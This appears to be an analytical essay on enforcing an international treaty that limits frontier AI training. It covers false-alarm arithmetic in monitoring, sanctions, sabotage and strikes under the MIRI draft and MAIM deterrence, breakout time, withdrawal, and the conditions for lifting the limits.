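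Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because a veto could only block that vote, no permanent member could use one to stop the sanctions from returning. They returned this way in September 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could similarly specify penalties in advance and require the violator to win a vote to avoid them. Other governments would still have to apply those penalties, which would be painful if the violator were their largest trading partner.

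The draft's deadlines are shorter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They may still be too long, because in five days 100,000 H100s could perform about 17 times as many operations as the draft allows in a training run. The deadlines are better suited to a hidden cluster of a thousand of these chips, which would take a month to reach the limit.

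### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose that 5 per cent of parties cheat, and that a monitoring method catches 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest parties. Of 1,000 parties, 50 would cheat, and the method would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 honest parties. Only 45 of the 140 flagged parties, or about 32 per cent, would be guilty.

A second check helps a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and its errors have unrelated causes. The table shows what happens if governments act only against parties that fail every check.

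| Checks failed | Cheats flagged, of 50 | Honest parties flagged, of 950 | Chance that a flagged party is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two | About 41 | About 10 | 81% |
| Three | About 36 | About 1 | 97% |

Requiring a party to fail every check lets more cheats escape, since two checks catch 81 per cent of them and three catch 73 per cent. A party that fails the first check and passes the second has a 5 per cent chance of being guilty, the same as before either check.

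The second check adds much less if the same innocent cause can set off both. An unusual but lawful computing job, for example, might produce odd readings on both a power meter and a heat sensor. If half of the honest parties that failed the first check also failed the second, only 46 per cent of the parties that failed both would be guilty. After a suspicious power reading, interviewing staff or inspecting the building would therefore be better than installing another meter.

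The result also depends on how common cheating is. If only one data centre in 1,000 hides a forbidden run, fewer than one in 100 of the sites flagged by a single check would be hiding one. Governments don't know the true rate, so they must rely on their own suspicions. A government that put the chance that its rival was cheating at 50 per cent would be 90 per cent sure after one alarm, while a neutral government that started at 5 per cent would still think the rival was probably innocent. This is a strong argument for letting governments outside the rivalry help decide whether a violation occurred.

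Alarms would also be frequent. An honest state tested this way every month would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming each result were independent. A single alarm can justify a question or a visit, but punishing states for one would mostly punish honest states.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Governments have proposed or used four main ways to stop a state that breaks the rules.

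| Response | How soon it takes effect | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chips | Over years | Prevent expansion and replacement | Existing chips keep running |
| Economic sanctions | Months or years | Make defiance expensive | Needs many countries, which also lose trade |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | Delay a project | The developer can usually start again |
| Military strikes | Hours | Destroy known data centres | Could start a war |

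Cutting off chips would be a severe penalty for most countries but, like the trade limits meant to make states join, would put little pressure on China. Sanctions can persuade a government to negotiate, as they helped do with Iran, but they can't stop a training run that takes a month.

To allow a faster response, the MIRI draft authorises "protective actions". A party with credible evidence that any state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

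A party could attack without anyone's permission. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American strike on it, even though the inspection might show that the strike was unnecessary. The United States could then veto a finding that the strike was unjustified. A better rule would let a suspected state pause any move towards a strike by admitting inspectors at once.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and its misuse less likely. The legal basis is weak, though. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Treaty members also cannot sign away a non-member's right to defend itself against them.

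The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which had already suspended its weapons programmes. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, and either might answer a strike on its territory with one of its own. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably also enforce the rules on others. That seems likely for sanctions, or for force against a small state, but a president willing to forgo profits from AI could still be unwilling to risk nuclear war over a suspicious data centre.

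### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

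The rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make this sequence clear in advance and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on acting first rather than retaliating, so the risk of sabotage can discourage investment even if nobody knows who carried it out.

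MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence and finds that it fails several. One condition is a line that rivals can see a developer cross. Hendrycks's main example is the point at which large numbers of AI systems conduct AI research without human help. Automation advances gradually, so a developer might approach that point without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act, and might then reach superintelligence before they could respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, raises a similar concern about sudden advances that rivals fail to notice.

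Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to one made before the damage. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides and stopped neither, though he admits the sample is small. If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to deter its rival has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and these are more likely to start a war.

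Other critics question whether threatening only the project gives a state any reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that the state loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well try to continue.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer many of these objections. They say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough to intervene. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that protecting a project properly would slow it down. The threat could also steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods. They argue that vague lines can deter too, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on America would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, even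 though nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies.

They are probably right that much of the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. But their comparison with cyberattacks is weaker, because everyone can see a blackout, while automated research can go on unseen inside a company's offices. Their point about poor security may not hold for long, because companies have to protect dangerous models from thieves, and much of that protection would also keep out saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

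Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to agreement, because states under threat have a reason to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't make a precise threat about something it needs inspections to see. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. That would give up some of the benefits of AI. Threats could then support a verification system, but not replace it.

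### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after abandoning the rules. To stop the state, the other parties have to notice, decide and act within that time.

A state that openly expelled the inspectors could use all the chips in its monitored data centres. With a million H100-equivalents, it could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, plus preparation time. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce the forbidden capability, and the state might also need many experiments. But at that speed, 24 hours' notice for an inspection, or years of sanctions, would matter little once a large state had decided to break out.

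Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. Other governments would have ample time to react, but nobody could run today's models on a large scale, so hospitals and businesses would lose the ones they use. Far fewer governments would sign such an agreement. Scher and colleagues therefore leave the chips in place and rely on strong verification and willingness to enforce the agreement, though they admit that the balance they chose may be wrong.

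Some measures fall between these two. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort if neither side trusted the monitoring, states disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would prevent secret training, but it would delay a state that openly broke the agreement only by the time needed to reconnect the chips. States would also lose the benefits of existing models. Dividing data centres into small groups of chips with slow connections between them would keep those benefits, and a violator would have to lay new cables before it could train a large model.

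Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A state could then keep using AI, but could lose its data centres as soon as it broke the rules. But the switches carry the same danger as chips that need a licence to run, and in a crisis each government might be tempted to use its switch first.

### Withdrawal

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

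The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and could leave the next day. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb less than four years later, and the sanctions that followed haven't made it give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions, so a veto can weaken a penalty long after the Security Council has imposed it.

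The MIRI draft uses the NPT's wording but requires 12 months' notice, twice what the landmine treaty requires. During that year the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its chip-making equipment. Afterwards it would still be subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

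A government leaving to build a forbidden model would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. The clause would mainly put such a government visibly in breach, so that the others could act before the year was over. A government leaving for an innocent reason, such as anger at how the council was run, would have to give up nearly all its AI infrastructure. Many legislatures would probably refuse to ratify a treaty on those terms.

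Attaching conditions to what members receive may be easier. If the treaty rewards a member with advanced chips, the supplier could lease them or keep them in a third country, and take them back if the member left. This would work well for most members but have little effect on the United States, which already has most of the chips, so the agreement would depend on American leaders continuing to want it.

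### Lifting the restrictions

A government may be more willing to accept strict limits if it knows what would end them. Scher and colleagues give their agreement no expiry date, but suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Strong protections against misuse and theft would also have to be in place, along with one internationally monitored project to continue the work. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

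Some of these conditions would be hard to judge. Researchers could build a track record only on weaker models, and experts might never agree that success with those would carry over to superintelligence. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place no matter how good the evidence was. *If Anyone Builds It* has the opposite weakness, because eight members of its 15-seat council could raise the training limit even if the other seven thought it dangerous.

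Negotiators could instead set an expiry date and require a vote to renew the limits. That would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but every developer would also know when to be ready to race. Narrower restrictions would be easier to end. For instance, a ban on advanced hacking models could lapse once tests showed that power grids and hospitals could withstand attacks by those models.

Leaders might also abandon the limits because they no longer trusted them. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project is close to superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence first. A false alarm would be especially dangerous then, because it could lead a government to end the agreement over a project that didn't exist.
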